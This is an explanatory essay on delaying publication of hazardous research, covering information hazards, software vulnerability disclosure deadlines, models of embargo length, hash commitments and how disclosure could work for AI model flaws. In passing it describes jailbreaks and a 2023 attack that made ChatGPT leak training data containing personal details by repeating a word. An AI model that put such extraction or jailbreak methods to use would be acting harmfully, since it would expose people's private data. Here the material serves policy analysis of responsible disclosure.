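# Delaying the publication of hazardous AI research: do timed release windows reduce risk?

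## What a publication delay is and what it is meant to do

In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic told the designers of HAWK, a proposed scheme for signing digital messages, that its researchers had used its model Claude to find an attack that halved the scheme's effective key strength. Anthropic made the attack public on 28 July, when it released *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) and a technical paper. By then the US government and some industry partners had advance copies.

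A publication delay is time deliberately left between making a finding and making it public, in order to reduce harm. Time spent in peer review does not count, and neither does a company's silence about a method it hopes to sell. People who know the finding during the delay usually agree to an embargo, a promise not to reveal it before a given date or event. The delay is meant to give defenders a head start on anyone who would misuse the finding. Defenders are any people or organizations that can reduce the harm, such as software makers, standards bodies, firms that screen orders for synthetic DNA, and safety researchers.

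The most settled form of publication delay is coordinated disclosure in software security. Someone who finds a vulnerability (a flaw that an attacker can use) tells the software's maker first, then tells the public after the maker issues a patch or a deadline passes. AI researchers mostly publish without waiting, by posting preprints, which are papers that go online before peer review. Biologists sometimes withhold details of dual-use research, which can serve both beneficial and harmful ends, without setting a release date.

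Publication delays have a modest aim. Partnership on AI, which brings together companies, academics and civil society groups, warns in its guidance on publishing AI research that such strategies make misuse harder for a while and "buy crucial time", but do not guarantee that a finding will never do harm. A delay therefore achieves nothing if nobody uses it to prepare, even if the finding stays secret throughout.

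The case for delay rests on the idea of an information hazard, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defined in *Information Hazards* as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Three of the types he distinguished matter here. A data hazard lies in the details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard arises from the general idea alone, as when a capable group learns that a fission bomb is possible and can then work out much of the rest. An attention hazard arises when someone points to a potent possibility that was already in the open literature. Holding back a paper protects the data well enough, but it does much less to protect the idea if word gets out that the finding exists (an existence leak), because a rival then knows that the search is worth making. Bostrom also thought that in many cases the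 best response to an information hazard is to ignore it, since the benefits of information so often outweigh the harms.

### Secrecy, restricted access and delayed models

A publication delay ends on a set date or when a condition is met, while permanent secrecy has no planned end. US policy, for example, treats information about nuclear weapons as "born secret", meaning it is classified from the start and can be released only after a formal evaluation. The distinction is less clear when a delay's condition is vague, such as "once it is safe". A fair test is whether an outsider could tell that the condition had been met. In a joint statement of 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had restricted access to the findings and gave no date for publishing their methods,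 so this could turn out to be either a long delay or permanent secrecy.

A publication delay sets when a finding becomes available to everyone, while restricted access limits who may see it. Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, treat what to release, when, and to whom as separate choices. In principle, these can be combined in any way, so a vetted group could keep a dataset to itself forever. In practice, most delays include some restricted access, because somebody has to know the finding in order to prepare for it. The distinction still matters because the two fail in different ways. Vetting fails when it admits the wrong person or excludes a defender nobody thought of. A delay can fail even with perfect vetting if someone else makes the same discovery before the delay ends.

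Delaying the release of a model also differs from delaying a publication. A model is something people run, and a laboratory can release it without publishing the findings behind it, or the reverse. In 2019, for example, OpenAI held back the larger versions of GPT-2, a text generator, and then released them in stages. A company that hosts a model on its own servers can also watch how people use it and withdraw it later, which nobody can do with a paper. Delaying the training of a model goes further, because it prevents findings that depend on the model. With a publication delay, people inside the laboratory who know the result can keep building on it.

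### Capability findings and safety findings

A capability finding shows how to make an AI system more capable, or that an AI system can now do something hazardous. Hazardous results that an AI produced, such as the HAWK attack, count as capability findings. A safety finding concerns how an AI system fails, how people can misuse it or how to protect it. Examples are a prompt that gets past a model's refusals and a method for detecting when a model is deceiving its users.

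Defenders can often act on a capability finding with much less than the full result. A website operator can change encryption schemes knowing only that the present one is weak, so withholding the method does the operator little harm. The delay mostly hinders attackers and other researchers, and it hinders some attackers more than others. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* that publication most helps people who are skilled enough to apply a result but not to discover it. A delay can stop these people, whereas a well-funded intelligence service may find the same result unaided, and an amateur may be unable to use the paper at all.

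The people who can defend against a flaw reported in a safety finding are largely its readers, who are developers at other companies, evaluators and academics. Many of them are unknown to the finder, and the flaw stays in the systems they are responsible for until they hear of it. Delay also postpones outside checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should open their evidence to hostile outside scrutiny early, because a false assurance of safety could be catastrophic. It allows exceptions for information hazards, but says that researchers who use one should list what they are withholding, justify it, offer some route of access and state a condition for reconsidering the decision.

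So the default case for delay looks weaker for safety findings. I think this argument has limits, though, because defensive knowledge can also help attackers.

The design of a detection system can show an attacker how to evade it, a problem Shevlane and Dafoe call transferability. Similarly, a prompt that defeats a model's refusals alerts the developer to a weakness that anyone else with the prompt can exploit. Classifying the prompt as a safety finding does not determine whether the developer will act on it before someone misuses it.

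### Five features of a delay

Five features describe any delay scheme: what starts the delay, how long it lasts, who is told about the research in the meantime, what can end the delay early, and who decides.

The delay may start at the discovery, at the first notice to defenders or when a journal accepts the paper. The choice matters because someone else could rediscover the result from the first day, while defenders gain nothing until they are told. Checking a result can also take time, as when two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to gain confidence in another of Claude's results, an attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher. Researchers who fear losing credit during the wait can publish a cryptographic hash of the paper, a short fingerprint that reveals nothing of the text but can later prove that the paper existed when the hash was published.

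Partnership on AI describes three ways to set the length of a delay. A timed release has a date announced in advance, an evented release waits for something to happen in the world, and periodic evaluation commits the finder only to a date for reconsidering publication. Disclosure deadlines in software security are timed releases.

It is easy to know whom to tell about a flaw when one company maintains the program, but in AI it is often unclear. Partnership on AI gives the example of realistic fake video, which exploits a weakness in human eyesight that no vendor can patch. Looking for the right people may also reveal the finding. One answer is to give different audiences different amounts of detail, which participants favoured in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026).

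A delay may end early because the fix is ready, because another group is about to publish, or because attacks have begun. If a scheme has no such conditions for ending early, the delay can continue after attackers have learned the information, and then it withholds it only from defenders. Someone also has to judge whether a condition has been met, and the finder, the software maker, a journal and a government may disagree. Whittlestone and Ovadya (2019), in *The tension between openness and prudence in responsible AI research*, want established processes for such decisions, partly so that laboratories cannot use the fear of misuse as an excuse for keeping advances to themselves.

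In the HAWK case, the designers had between four and eight weeks' notice, starting in June. The US government and industry partners also knew of the finding before it was published. Anthropic described no event that would have ended the delay early, and it coordinated the announcement with a public mailing list of NIST, the US standards agency assessing the scheme. These arrangements mattered little because HAWK was still a candidate and no product relied on it.

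### The basic calculation

Suppose that others rediscover the finding independently at a yearly rate *a*, and that it leaks at a yearly rate *b*. Either event ends the secret, so the rates add. In a very short stretch of time, the chance that the secret fails is (*a* + *b*) times the length of the stretch in years. Multiplying together the chances of surviving each short stretch gives the chance that the finding is still secret after *T* years:

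exp(−(*a* + *b*)*T*)

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses the same mathematics for AI models rather than findings, adding up the rates at which an adversary might develop, steal or otherwise obtain a substitute for a model that its maker withholds. He also states what a head start requires: defenders must finish before the adversary succeeds and before the scheduled release. If defenders finish at a yearly rate *m*, the chance that they manage this within a window of *T* years is

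*m* / (*a* + *b* + *m*) × [1 − exp(−(*a* + *b* + *m*)*T*)]

Suppose, using invented numbers, that *a* is 0.3, *b* is 0.1 and *m* is 2. This value of *m* means that defenders need six months on average.

| Length of window | Chance the finding is still secret at the end | Chance defenders finish in time |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 90% | 38% |
| 6 months | 82% | 58% |
| 1 year | 67% | 76% |
| 2 years | 45% | 83% |

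A second year of delay raises the defenders' chances of finishing in time by only about seven percentage points, and it doubles the wait for everyone else. No delay, however long, raises those chances above 83%, because in one case out of six the result stops being secret before the defenders finish.

A delay can also do harm if defenders would have worked faster with the finding public, since more people could then look for a fix, including people the finder would never have thought to tell. With the same invented numbers, if the finder waits until the defenders finish, the secret fails first one time in six. The defenders then need another six months on average, so the expected exposure is one month. Publishing at once exposes everyone for as long as the defenders take, so it reduces expected exposure only if publicity cuts their average time from six months to less than one. In general,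 publicity has to speed defenders up by a factor of more than 1 + *m*/(*a* + *b*). If the secret is as likely to fail first as the defenders are to finish first, doubling their speed makes the expected exposure equal either way.

This comparison is crude because it treats every failure of the secret as though it enabled an attacker. The person who rediscovers the finding may be harmless, and publication enables far more people than one rediscovery does. Both points favour delay. A point against delay is that attackers need time to turn a paper into an attack, which gives defenders some time even after publication. The rates are not constant either. Telling more defenders may raise *m*, but it probably raises *b* too, and an existence leak raises *a*. A new AI model that many people can use could raise *a* suddenly. Commey's model leaves out such shocks, which affect several parties at once.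 His central warning still applies to findings: if capable adversaries have other routes to the knowledge and scattered defenders do not, withholding it can delay the defenders more than the adversaries.

### Three positions

Supporters of a fixed deadline would tell defenders first and publish on a date set in advance, whether or not the defenders are ready, so that they have time to act and a reason not to put it off. Supporters of immediate publication argue that a finding does the most good when anyone can check it and act on it, and that attackers will often have it soon anyway. Others would set no date and share the most dangerous details only with vetted people until the risk has fallen. They argue that some findings have no defence in sight, so a deadline would only delay the harm.

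Much of the disagreement is about the quantities in the formula, namely whether defenders can use the time, how soon someone else will find the same thing, and whether embargoes hold. The three camps also disagree about two issues outside the formula, which are how much delay hinders later research and whose interest it serves when the people who decide to delay publication also profit from the delay.

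## The case for a fixed deadline: how software security does it

CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University, passes reports of software flaws to the companies responsible. In October 2000 it announced that it would publish each flaw 45 days after the first report, whether or not a patch existed. It kept the right to move the date in unusual cases, such as when attackers were already using the flaw (CERT/CC, 2000). Such deadlines have since become normal in software security, though the people who run them disagree about how long they should be.

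The main argument for a fixed deadline is that without one, the maker of a flawed product can leave the flaw unfixed. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws in widely used software, came to this view from experience. For over a decade, its researchers had let makers choose the publication date, on the theory that publishing a flaw before it was fixed would expose users to attack. Google Project Zero (2019) reports that many fixes took more than six months and some never came. A maker that believes only it and the finder know of a flaw has no reason to hurry. The team thinks this belief is usually unsafe, because attackers regularly find or buy the same flaws as researchers.

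The argument against publishing immediately is that attackers learn of a flaw before users have a patch. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, which still sets a 45-day deadline, warns that "gratuitously announcing vulnerabilities may not be in the best interest of public safety". CERT/CC also thinks a deadline discourages people who find flaws from publishing them on their own. In its experience, programmers and administrators who see no responsible route to publication often feel they must publish a flaw themselves to force the maker to act.

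Enforcing a deadline means publishing some unpatched flaws. Project Zero argues that this changes little for attackers in the short term. A typical report covers only one of several flaws that a real attack has to combine, and a group able to build the rest of the attack could usually have found another flaw without the report. A patch also tends to arrive soon after a missed deadline.

### One report from notice to publication

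Under the rules that Project Zero adopted on 13 November 2026, a 90-day period starts when the team privately sends the software's maker a technical description of the flaw. Soon afterwards the team posts a public notice with the maker's name, the product and the date of the report, but no technical details. The maker confirms the flaw, writes and tests a patch, and sends it to users. On day 90 the team publishes its full report, even if there is no patch. Google Project Zero's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* gives an example in which the maker releases its patch on day 47 and the details still come out on day 90.

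From 2021 until this change, the rule was "90+30". If a maker patched a flaw within 90 days, the team published the flaw 30 days after the patch, so that users had time to install the update. A maker about to miss the deadline could get a grace period of up to 14 days if it committed to a date. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, explains that the team dropped the extra 30 days because attackers with language models can now work out a flaw from its patch almost immediately. It dropped the grace period because it now reports too many flaws to negotiate over each one.

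Project Zero sometimes publishes before the deadline. It publishes after seven days if attackers are already using the flaw against users. It can publish immediately if someone else has released the details, and it will publish early if the maker asks. Extensions are much rarer. By July 2025 the team had extended the deadline for ten of 2,103 reports, in five separate episodes. The longest wait was 216 days, for Spectre and Meltdown, processor design flaws that chip companies and operating system makers had to handle together.

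The early public notice began as a trial in July 2025. Willis (2025), who announced it for Project Zero, wanted to address a delay in supply chains. A chip company may fix a flaw in its driver long before phone makers pass the fix on, and phone owners remain exposed until they do. The notice tells phone makers that a fix is on its way and lets them ask about it. It is a deliberate existence leak, but Willis argues that it gives attackers almost no useful information, since everyone already assumes that complex software contains flaws. This reasoning applies poorly to findings whose existence is a surprise, because news that someone has broken a particular cipher narrows an attacker's search far more than news of a bug in a phone driver.

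The schemes also differ in whom they tell during the wait. Project Zero normally shares its reports only with the maker, because it has seen wider sharing lead to leaks, slower patches and arbitrary choices about whom to include. CERT/CC tells anyone it trusts who can contribute to a solution, which can include makers whose products don't have the flaw and operators of critical infrastructure it believes is at risk.

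### How long the clock runs

CERT/CC chose 45 days because it thinks large organizations already struggle to meet that deadline, so a shorter one would not realistically help. It allows more time when a fix requires changing a standard or the core of an operating system, and less for especially serious threats. Project Zero has so far allowed 90 days, but makes far fewer exceptions.

A much shorter limit applies on a private mailing list for companies and projects that package Linux for users. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists* sets a maximum of 14 days, with less than seven preferred, and instructs reporters not to ask for more. The 14 days are mostly for packaging and testing a patch that already exists, so comparing them with the 90 days, which cover different work, is misleading. The list's rules encourage reporters to contact the software's developers first,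 and for flaws in the Linux kernel (the core of the system) require them to wait for the fix before writing to the list.

| Scheme | What starts the clock | Time until publication | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | Report to the maker | 90 days; 60 from February 2027 and 30 from January 2028 | 7 days if attacks have begun; extensions very rare |
| CERT/CC | First report | 45 days | Earlier or later, case by case; makers can negotiate |
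| Linux distributors' list | First message to the list | At most 14 days | Almost none in the rules |

The date an embargo starts can matter as much as its length. According to a proposed 2023 revision of the kernel's documentation, archived by Patchew, the kernel's security team counts an embargo from the moment a fix is available, while the distributors' list counts from the first message, whether or not a fix exists. A finder who writes to the list too early can therefore run out of time before there is a fix to package. Solar Designer (2023), who runs the list, conceded that 14 days might not always be enough, especially for flaws in processors. He said such cases had caused little trouble mainly because almost nobody had brought them to the list.

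The list also publishes how long its embargoes last. From January to October 2026 it received 139 reports, and Openwall recorded a median embargo of 6.7 days and a mean of 8.6. Although this is the strictest scheme, several embargoes ran well past its limit. The longest lasted almost 58 days, for a report that had arrived with a request for a 90-day embargo and was labelled "AI slop" in the eventual public message.

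### Why a software maker waits too long

Ashish Arora, Rahul Telang and Hao Xu gave the argument for deadlines a mathematical form in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (2008). In their model, a planner acting for the public chooses how long to keep the flaw secret, and the maker then chooses when to release a patch. Patching sooner costs the maker more. Patching later costs users more, because attackers have longer to exploit the flaw. The maker bears only part of the users' losses, through lost sales and a worse reputation. If *T* is the day of publication and *t* the day of the patch, the maker minimizes

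*C*(*t*) + *λL*(*t*, *T*)

where *C* is the cost of producing the patch by day *t*, *L* is the users' losses and *λ* is the fraction of those losses that the maker bears. Society as a whole bears *C* + *L*. Since *λ* is less than one, a maker left alone typically patches later than would be best for everyone.

A simplified version with invented numbers shows how a deadline helps. Suppose producing a patch in *t* days costs the maker 3,600/*t* units, so halving the time doubles the cost. Users lose 1 unit a day while the flaw is secret, because some attackers will find it unaided, and 16 units a day if the details are public but there is still no patch. The maker bears a quarter of these losses.

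On day *t*, waiting one more day saves the maker about 3,600/*t*² units in patching costs. With no deadline, the maker waits until this saving falls to a quarter of a unit, on day 120. Society would want it to patch when the saving falls to the full unit, on day 60. Once the flaw is public, each further day costs the maker 4 units, so it would patch on day 30 if the flaw had been public from the start.

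| Publication | Patch released | Patching cost | Users' losses | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | Day 30 | 120 | 480 | 600 |
| Day 30 | Day 30 | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| Day 60 | Day 60 | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 40 | 90 | 130 |
| No deadline | Day 120 | 30 | 120 | 150 |

With a deadline of 60 or 90 days, the maker releases its patch on the last permitted day, because finishing earlier would save it little and finishing later would cost it 4 units a day. Arora, Telang and Xu also find that the patch and the publication date sometimes coincide. But in the top two rows, moving publication from day 30 to day 0 only leaves users exposed for a month. The patch doesn't arrive any sooner, because the maker is already working as fast as it is willing to.

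The best window is very long if attackers are unlikely to find the flaw by themselves, since secrecy then does users almost no harm. A deadline also adds little if the maker already bears nearly all of its users' losses. The best window is zero if attackers already have the flaw and users can protect themselves, for example by switching off the affected feature.

Arora, Telang and Xu examine such workarounds in an extension of their model. The possibility of a workaround justifies a shorter secret period, but publication also exposes the users who can't apply it, so total losses can rise. In another extension, the maker chooses the quality of the patch as well as its date, and more time doesn't always lead to a better patch.

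### How fast makers patch in practice

In *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (2010), Arora and Telang, with Ramayya Krishnan and Yubao Yang, tested whether publication makes companies release patches faster. They combined records from CERT/CC with those of SecurityFocus, a public source of information about flaws. Some flaws had become public before a patch existed and others had not, so the researchers could estimate how disclosure changed the chance that a company that hadn't yet patched a flaw would do so at any given moment.

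Disclosure made software makers nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given time. For a maker with a steady chance of patching and an average wait of 100 days, a two-and-a-half-fold increase in that chance would cut the wait to 40 days. Makers of open-source software patched faster than makers of closed software, and severe flaws got quicker responses. Makers responded more slowly when the disclosure came from a source other than CERT/CC, so who publishes a flaw seems to matter as well as when. A second data set gave consistent results.

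This is good evidence that publicity puts pressure on companies, with two reservations. The flaws that became public early were not chosen at random and may have been urgent for other reasons. The records also come from the early 2000s, when companies had much less practice at issuing patches.

The result doesn't support publishing everything immediately. By the previous section's calculation, immediate publication reduces users' expected exposure only if it speeds defenders up by a factor of more than 1 divided by the chance that secrecy fails before they finish. If publication makes defenders two and a half times as fast, that chance has to be above 40%. When secrecy is likely to hold until the patch is ready, a deadline can put some of the same pressure on defenders while exposing fewer users.

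Project Zero's own records are consistent with this. Between February 2015 and July 2025, makers fixed 1,629 of 1,927 flaws within 90 days and another 238 during the 14-day grace period. Project Zero published the remaining 60, about 3%, without a patch. It also found that one company responded 40% faster over a seven-year period and that another doubled the frequency of its security updates. These figures have no comparison group, and a report from Google probably gets more attention than one from a student. Still, roughly one fix in eight arrived during the grace period, which suggests that many companies were working to the deadline.

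Volunteers may behave differently. GNOME (2026), which develops a free desktop for Linux, found that its maintainers either fixed a flaw within about three weeks or never fixed it, so the rest of a 90-day window achieved nothing. After publication, contributors from outside the regular team sometimes attempted the fix. For a project like this, the deadline matters more because it lets other people start to help than because it puts pressure on the maintainer.

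### Why the windows became shorter in 2026

AI systems began reporting flaws in bulk in 2026, which made the old deadlines harder to keep. Project Zero now finds several flaws a week in software where it once found a few a year. The Linux distributors' list received 69 reports in the first half of 2026, up from 40 in the same period of 2025, according to Openwall. At GNOME, reports made without AI had become unusual by July.

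The larger problem is that different people's AI systems find the same flaws. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) says that a 90-day window made sense when a flaw could be expected to stay private for months, which the company no longer expects. Models can also help makers write patches faster. If AI raised the users' daily losses during secrecy from 1 unit to 4 in the invented example above, the best deadline would fall from 60 days to 30, even with no change in the cost of patches.

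From January 2027, Anthropic will give software makers 30 days to fix high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 days to fix others, instead of the current 90. It will also publish full technical details 30 days after a patch, down from 45. It will make exceptions for critical infrastructure, other software that is hard to update, and flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero is moving more gradually and will not reach 30 days until 2028. GNOME had already cut its deadline from 90 days to 30 for flaws reported since August.

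Anthropic and Project Zero disagree about whether a flaw's severity should affect its deadline. Silvanovich argues that it shouldn't, because attackers are no more likely to find a serious flaw than a minor one. But the model above depends on expected loss, which is the chance of discovery multiplied by the damage. If two flaws are equally easy to find and fix, the more damaging one should have the shorter deadline, as in Anthropic's policy. Project Zero has a better reason for using a single deadline, which is that computers can apply it without negotiation. It also reports only flaws that it considers substantial.

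The companies that receive Project Zero's reports raised several objections to suddenly shortening its deadline. Attackers would get details of unpatched flaws while companies were still improving their processes. Companies might also rush to fix whatever had the nearest deadline and leave more dangerous flaws unfixed. And a company that knew it couldn't meet a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero accepted enough of this to shorten the deadline in stages.

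AI has made the first objection more serious. When Project Zero earlier defended publishing unpatched flaws, it assumed that turning a report into a working attack took considerable skill and effort. If a language model can do much of that work, each missed deadline helps attackers more than it used to. AI therefore strengthens the case for finishing patches sooner, but it also makes publishing before they are finished more dangerous, so a shorter deadline reduces risk only if software makers can meet it.

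The Linux kernel developers have gone furthest. In November 2026 they revised their guide to reporting flaws (Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*). When someone finds a flaw with the help of AI, the fix goes through the normal public process at once. The code that triggers the flaw goes privately to the maintainers, and the public description of the fix leaves out how to exploit the flaw. According to the guide, several researchers often find such flaws on the same day, so keeping them private "would protect nobody".

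GNOME rejected an immediate-publication rule of this kind as extreme and unkind to maintainers, who might feel they had to drop everything. There is also a practical objection. Willy Tarreau, who prepared the kernel's new guide, had written in April that he was releasing fixes quickly and leaving unneeded details out of their descriptions. In a mailing-list exchange that Greg KH (2026) joined, Yves-Alexis Perez replied that this also hides security fixes from the people who build products on the software. They can't examine every change to every project, and without a warning they miss some of the important ones. Kaufman (2026) describes the opposite problem in *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, where an outsider noticed a quiet public fix, understood what it meant for security and announced it.

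Others want people to keep control of more of the process. Zorz (2026) reports in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* that OpenAI's plan for handling flaws found by AI has five stages and lets the maintainers decide who learns of a flaw first. Fox (2026), of the software company Red Hat, argues in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse* that the speed of AI doesn't remove the need for a process based on people and trust.

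Makers also have to see a deadline enforced to believe in it, and the growing number of reports makes enforcement harder. When Anthropic announced its new policy, it admitted that some high- and critical-severity flaws had passed its existing 90-day deadline without publication, and it gave the maintainers another 30 days. The extension may have been kind to overworked volunteers, but a maker that sees deadlines pass without publication has less reason to fear the next one. Project Zero's automatic rule is partly a way to avoid this.

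### Proving possession without revealing the finding

During a delay, outsiders have to trust the finder's claim that there is anything to disclose. A hash commitment, which also protects a researcher's claim to credit, lets them check later. The finder first publishes only a hash of the full report, then releases the report when the embargo ends. Anyone can then hash the report the same way and see whether the results match.

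This works because a good hash function makes it easy to compute a hash from a text but practically impossible to recover the text from the hash. It is also practically impossible to find a second text with the same hash, so the finder can't change the report afterwards. If a short report says little more than which part of a program is faulty, an attacker could hash every likely version and look for a match. The finder can prevent this by adding a long random string to the report before hashing it and keeping the string secret until publication.

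Security researchers have for years announced flaws before publishing the details. In an online discussion under *Policy and Disclosure*, the commenter tptacek compared Project Zero's early notices to the old habit of announcing a "nasty" flaw in a named product along with the hash of a report.

Anthropic used the method on a larger scale in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview. It gave the model to selected organizations through Project Glasswing but did not release it to the public. The model had found thousands of previously unknown flaws, more than 99% of which were still unpatched. According to Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*, Anthropic published cryptographic commitments to details it was withholding and promised to release those details once patches were in place.

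A commitment helps a deadline scheme mainly by giving the delay a public starting date, so that outsiders can later work out how long the maker had. It doesn't prove that the text is correct or oblige anyone to publish it. A dishonest finder could publish the hashes of a hundred guesses and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right.

### Flaws in AI models

Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues argue in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025) for bringing much of this system to AI. They say that outside researchers who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems lack the reporting channels that software security has built up. They propose a standard form for reporting flaws and rules of conduct for the researchers who look for them. They also want AI companies to run disclosure programmes that cover many kinds of flaw and protect researchers from legal action, and they call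 for shared infrastructure to send each report to everyone it affects.

The last proposal addresses a difference between AI models and ordinary software. A phone driver usually has one maker, but a jailbreak (a prompt that gets past a model's refusals) may work on models from several companies. If the finder tells only one of them, the others can't use the delay to work on a fix. If the finder tells all of them, a leak becomes more likely because more people know about the jailbreak. The companies may also need different amounts of time, so someone has to set a single date for all of them.

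Researchers have already applied a software-style deadline to a flaw in an AI model. In 2023 Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues found that ChatGPT, when asked to repeat a single word forever, would eventually produce passages from its training data, some containing personal details. They informed OpenAI on 30 August and published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* on 28 November, 90 days later.

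The case also illustrates the main objection to using deadlines for AI, that a trained model often can't be patched. OpenAI could block requests to repeat a word forever, but the model would still have memorized the text. A programmer can often fix a software bug by changing a few lines, but a model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, and nobody knows which to change. Further training may stop one version of a jailbreak and leave a slightly different one working. On this view, publishing at the deadline gives the public a working attack on a system that its maker can't repair.

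Longpre and colleagues' proposal meets part of this objection because it covers whole AI systems and everyone they affect, not just models. A company can filter a model's inputs and outputs, watch for suspicious use, or restrict who can use a feature. A business whose product uses the model can stop using it for a risky task. These measures don't repair the model, but they can reduce the harm, and advance notice gives people time to take them. Software makers sometimes do the same when they switch off a faulty feature before they have a patch.

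A fixed deadline may suit AI flaws better than a promise to publish after a flaw is repaired. With a jailbreak, the company and the finder could argue indefinitely about whether the latest filter counts as a repair. Project Zero had similar arguments over ordinary software, and its new rule avoids them because publication no longer depends on whether the flaw counts as repaired.

The reply is much weaker for models that people can download and run themselves. The developer can't add a filter to those copies or withdraw them. Some users could protect themselves if they heard about the flaw, but the developer doesn't know who many of the users are and has no private way to tell them. For these models, a deadline gives the developer time to improve its next release, but most people using the current one learn of the flaw on the same day as the attackers.

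## The case for publishing at once: preprints and open research

Many people who run a downloaded AI model first learn of a flaw from its publication. Supporters of immediate publication think most hazardous findings are like this. A finder can't identify everyone who needs to know, so a private warning reaches a few well-connected organizations and leaves everyone else unknowingly exposed. Once a finding is public, outsiders may also spot errors the finder missed. During an embargo, the people who know about it can exploit their early knowledge. Delay also hinders later research, an effect economists have measured for patents.

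### The full-disclosure argument

Security researchers call this position full disclosure, meaning that whoever finds a flaw publishes all the details. *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* (Johnson, 2017) traces the idea to weaknesses in locks and safes around 1853. In 2001 Scott Culp, manager of Microsoft's security response centre, called the practice "information anarchy" and said everyone would be safer if researchers kept the details to themselves. In *Bug secrecy vs. full disclosure*, the security expert Bruce Schneier (2001) accused Microsoft of leading a campaign to restrict information about flaws.

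Schneier's 2007 essay *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'* gave a fuller argument. He argued that secrecy protects users only if attackers can't find the flaw on their own and the software's maker fixes flaws that the public doesn't know about. He thinks both assumptions are false, the second because makers bear little of their users' losses and so fix flaws mainly to avoid bad publicity.

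Schneier supports this with a short history. Researchers at first reported flaws privately, and companies ignored them or threatened to sue. When researchers then announced flaws but withheld the details, companies dismissed the flaws as "theoretical". Companies began fixing flaws only when researchers published everything. Companies and some researchers later agreed that companies would be told about flaws privately before publication. Schneier calls this a good idea, but only as long as the threat of full publication remains.

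That last concession weakens the case against delay. The history Schneier describes is good evidence against a delay that the maker controls, but a fixed deadline keeps the threat of publication he wants and exposes users less while the maker works on a fix. The case for publishing at once therefore has to rest on its benefits to people other than the maker. In *The 3 Dirty Little Secrets of Disclosure*, Securosis names users who could harden their own systems and security firms that could build protection for their customers. It also concedes that full disclosure helps attackers, who can use modern tools to produce a working attack within hours or days of publication.

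### Defenders nobody thought to tell

AI companies used to publish much of what outside defenders would need. Tim Fist, Saif Khan and colleagues note in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that OpenAI described the architecture, training recipe and data of its GPT-3 model in 2020, and that Google published detailed results in 2022 on how a model's abilities grow with computing power and data. A 2026 open letter in support of downloadable models, quoted on Simon Willison's weblog, argues for a return to such openness. Its signatories believe that a broad community can examine models, find their weaknesses and develop safeguards, while closed models can fail in ways that outsiders can't detect.

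METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has first-hand experience of doing research under confidentiality. When it prepared a public report on the risk of AI companies losing control of their models, it had to justify in advance each question it put to the companies, which could also redact what they had told it. For months, only a few METR staff could see and discuss all the material. One of them writes in Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* that many new considerations came up as soon as a wider group of peers could join the discussion. In a related exercise, one employee worked alone for three weeks without being able to tell his manager how it was going.

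This is one participant's account, and the companies were presumably protecting trade secrets as well as dangerous details. But a small group is likely to miss things whatever the reason for the secrecy.

The calculation in the first section can show how much it matters that some defenders are not warned. It assumes, with invented numbers, that secrecy fails at a rate of 0.4 a year and that defenders need six months on average. Immediate publication would then expose everyone for six months on average. If the finder waits a year before publishing, the average falls to about a month and a half for users whose defenders get a private warning.

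Users whose defenders hear nothing until publication do worse. They are exposed for about eight months, because their defenders still need six months after publication and attackers may have had the finding for some time before it. The average length of that extra period, in years, is

*T* − [1 − exp(−(*a* + *b*)*T*)] / (*a* + *b*)

which comes to about two months here. On these numbers, the delay reduces total exposure only if private warnings reach the defenders of at least a third of users. The share has to be higher if publicity would make defenders work faster.

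A warning to the maker of a phone driver can easily pass this test because the maker's patch eventually protects most users, but a warning about a downloadable model often can't. The argument for full disclosure is therefore strongest where the finder knows few of the defenders, and much weaker where one company can fix the problem for nearly everyone.

### How preprint servers screen papers

Most AI researchers post their papers on arXiv, a preprint server that also covers physics and mathematics. Biologists and medical researchers have their own servers, bioRxiv and medRxiv, which have both described their procedures (bioRxiv, 2022; medRxiv, 2022). All three hold a paper briefly before posting it, but none does so to give defenders time to prepare.

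| Server | Who screens papers | Published question about harm | Usual wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | Volunteer subject experts | None | From six hours to just over three days |
| bioRxiv | Staff, then volunteer senior scientists | Could posting the paper harm the public? | 24–48 hours |
| medRxiv | Staff, then volunteer clinicians and health professionals | Could posting the paper harm the public? | 2–4 days |

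The wait starts when the author submits the paper and ends when the screeners finish. Only the screeners and any advisers they consult see the paper during the wait, so nobody can use the time to prepare a defence. There is no rule for ending the wait early, and little need for one. The author chooses when to submit, which leaves the server's operators to decide only whether to post the paper.

On arXiv, a paper goes up unless somebody objects. arXiv's page for *volunteer moderators* estimates that a moderator typically checks ten papers a day in about ten minutes. Moderators check that each paper is in the right subject area and of interest to researchers, and if it looks acceptable they do nothing. On most weekdays, a paper submitted by 2 p.m. US Eastern time appears at 8 p.m. the same day, according to *Availability of submissions*. If a moderator wants more time, arXiv usually resolves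 the matter within 48 hours, as it explains in *Why is my submission on Hold?* Its published reasons for rejecting papers include poor scholarship and plagiarism but not danger, though it doesn't claim the list is complete.

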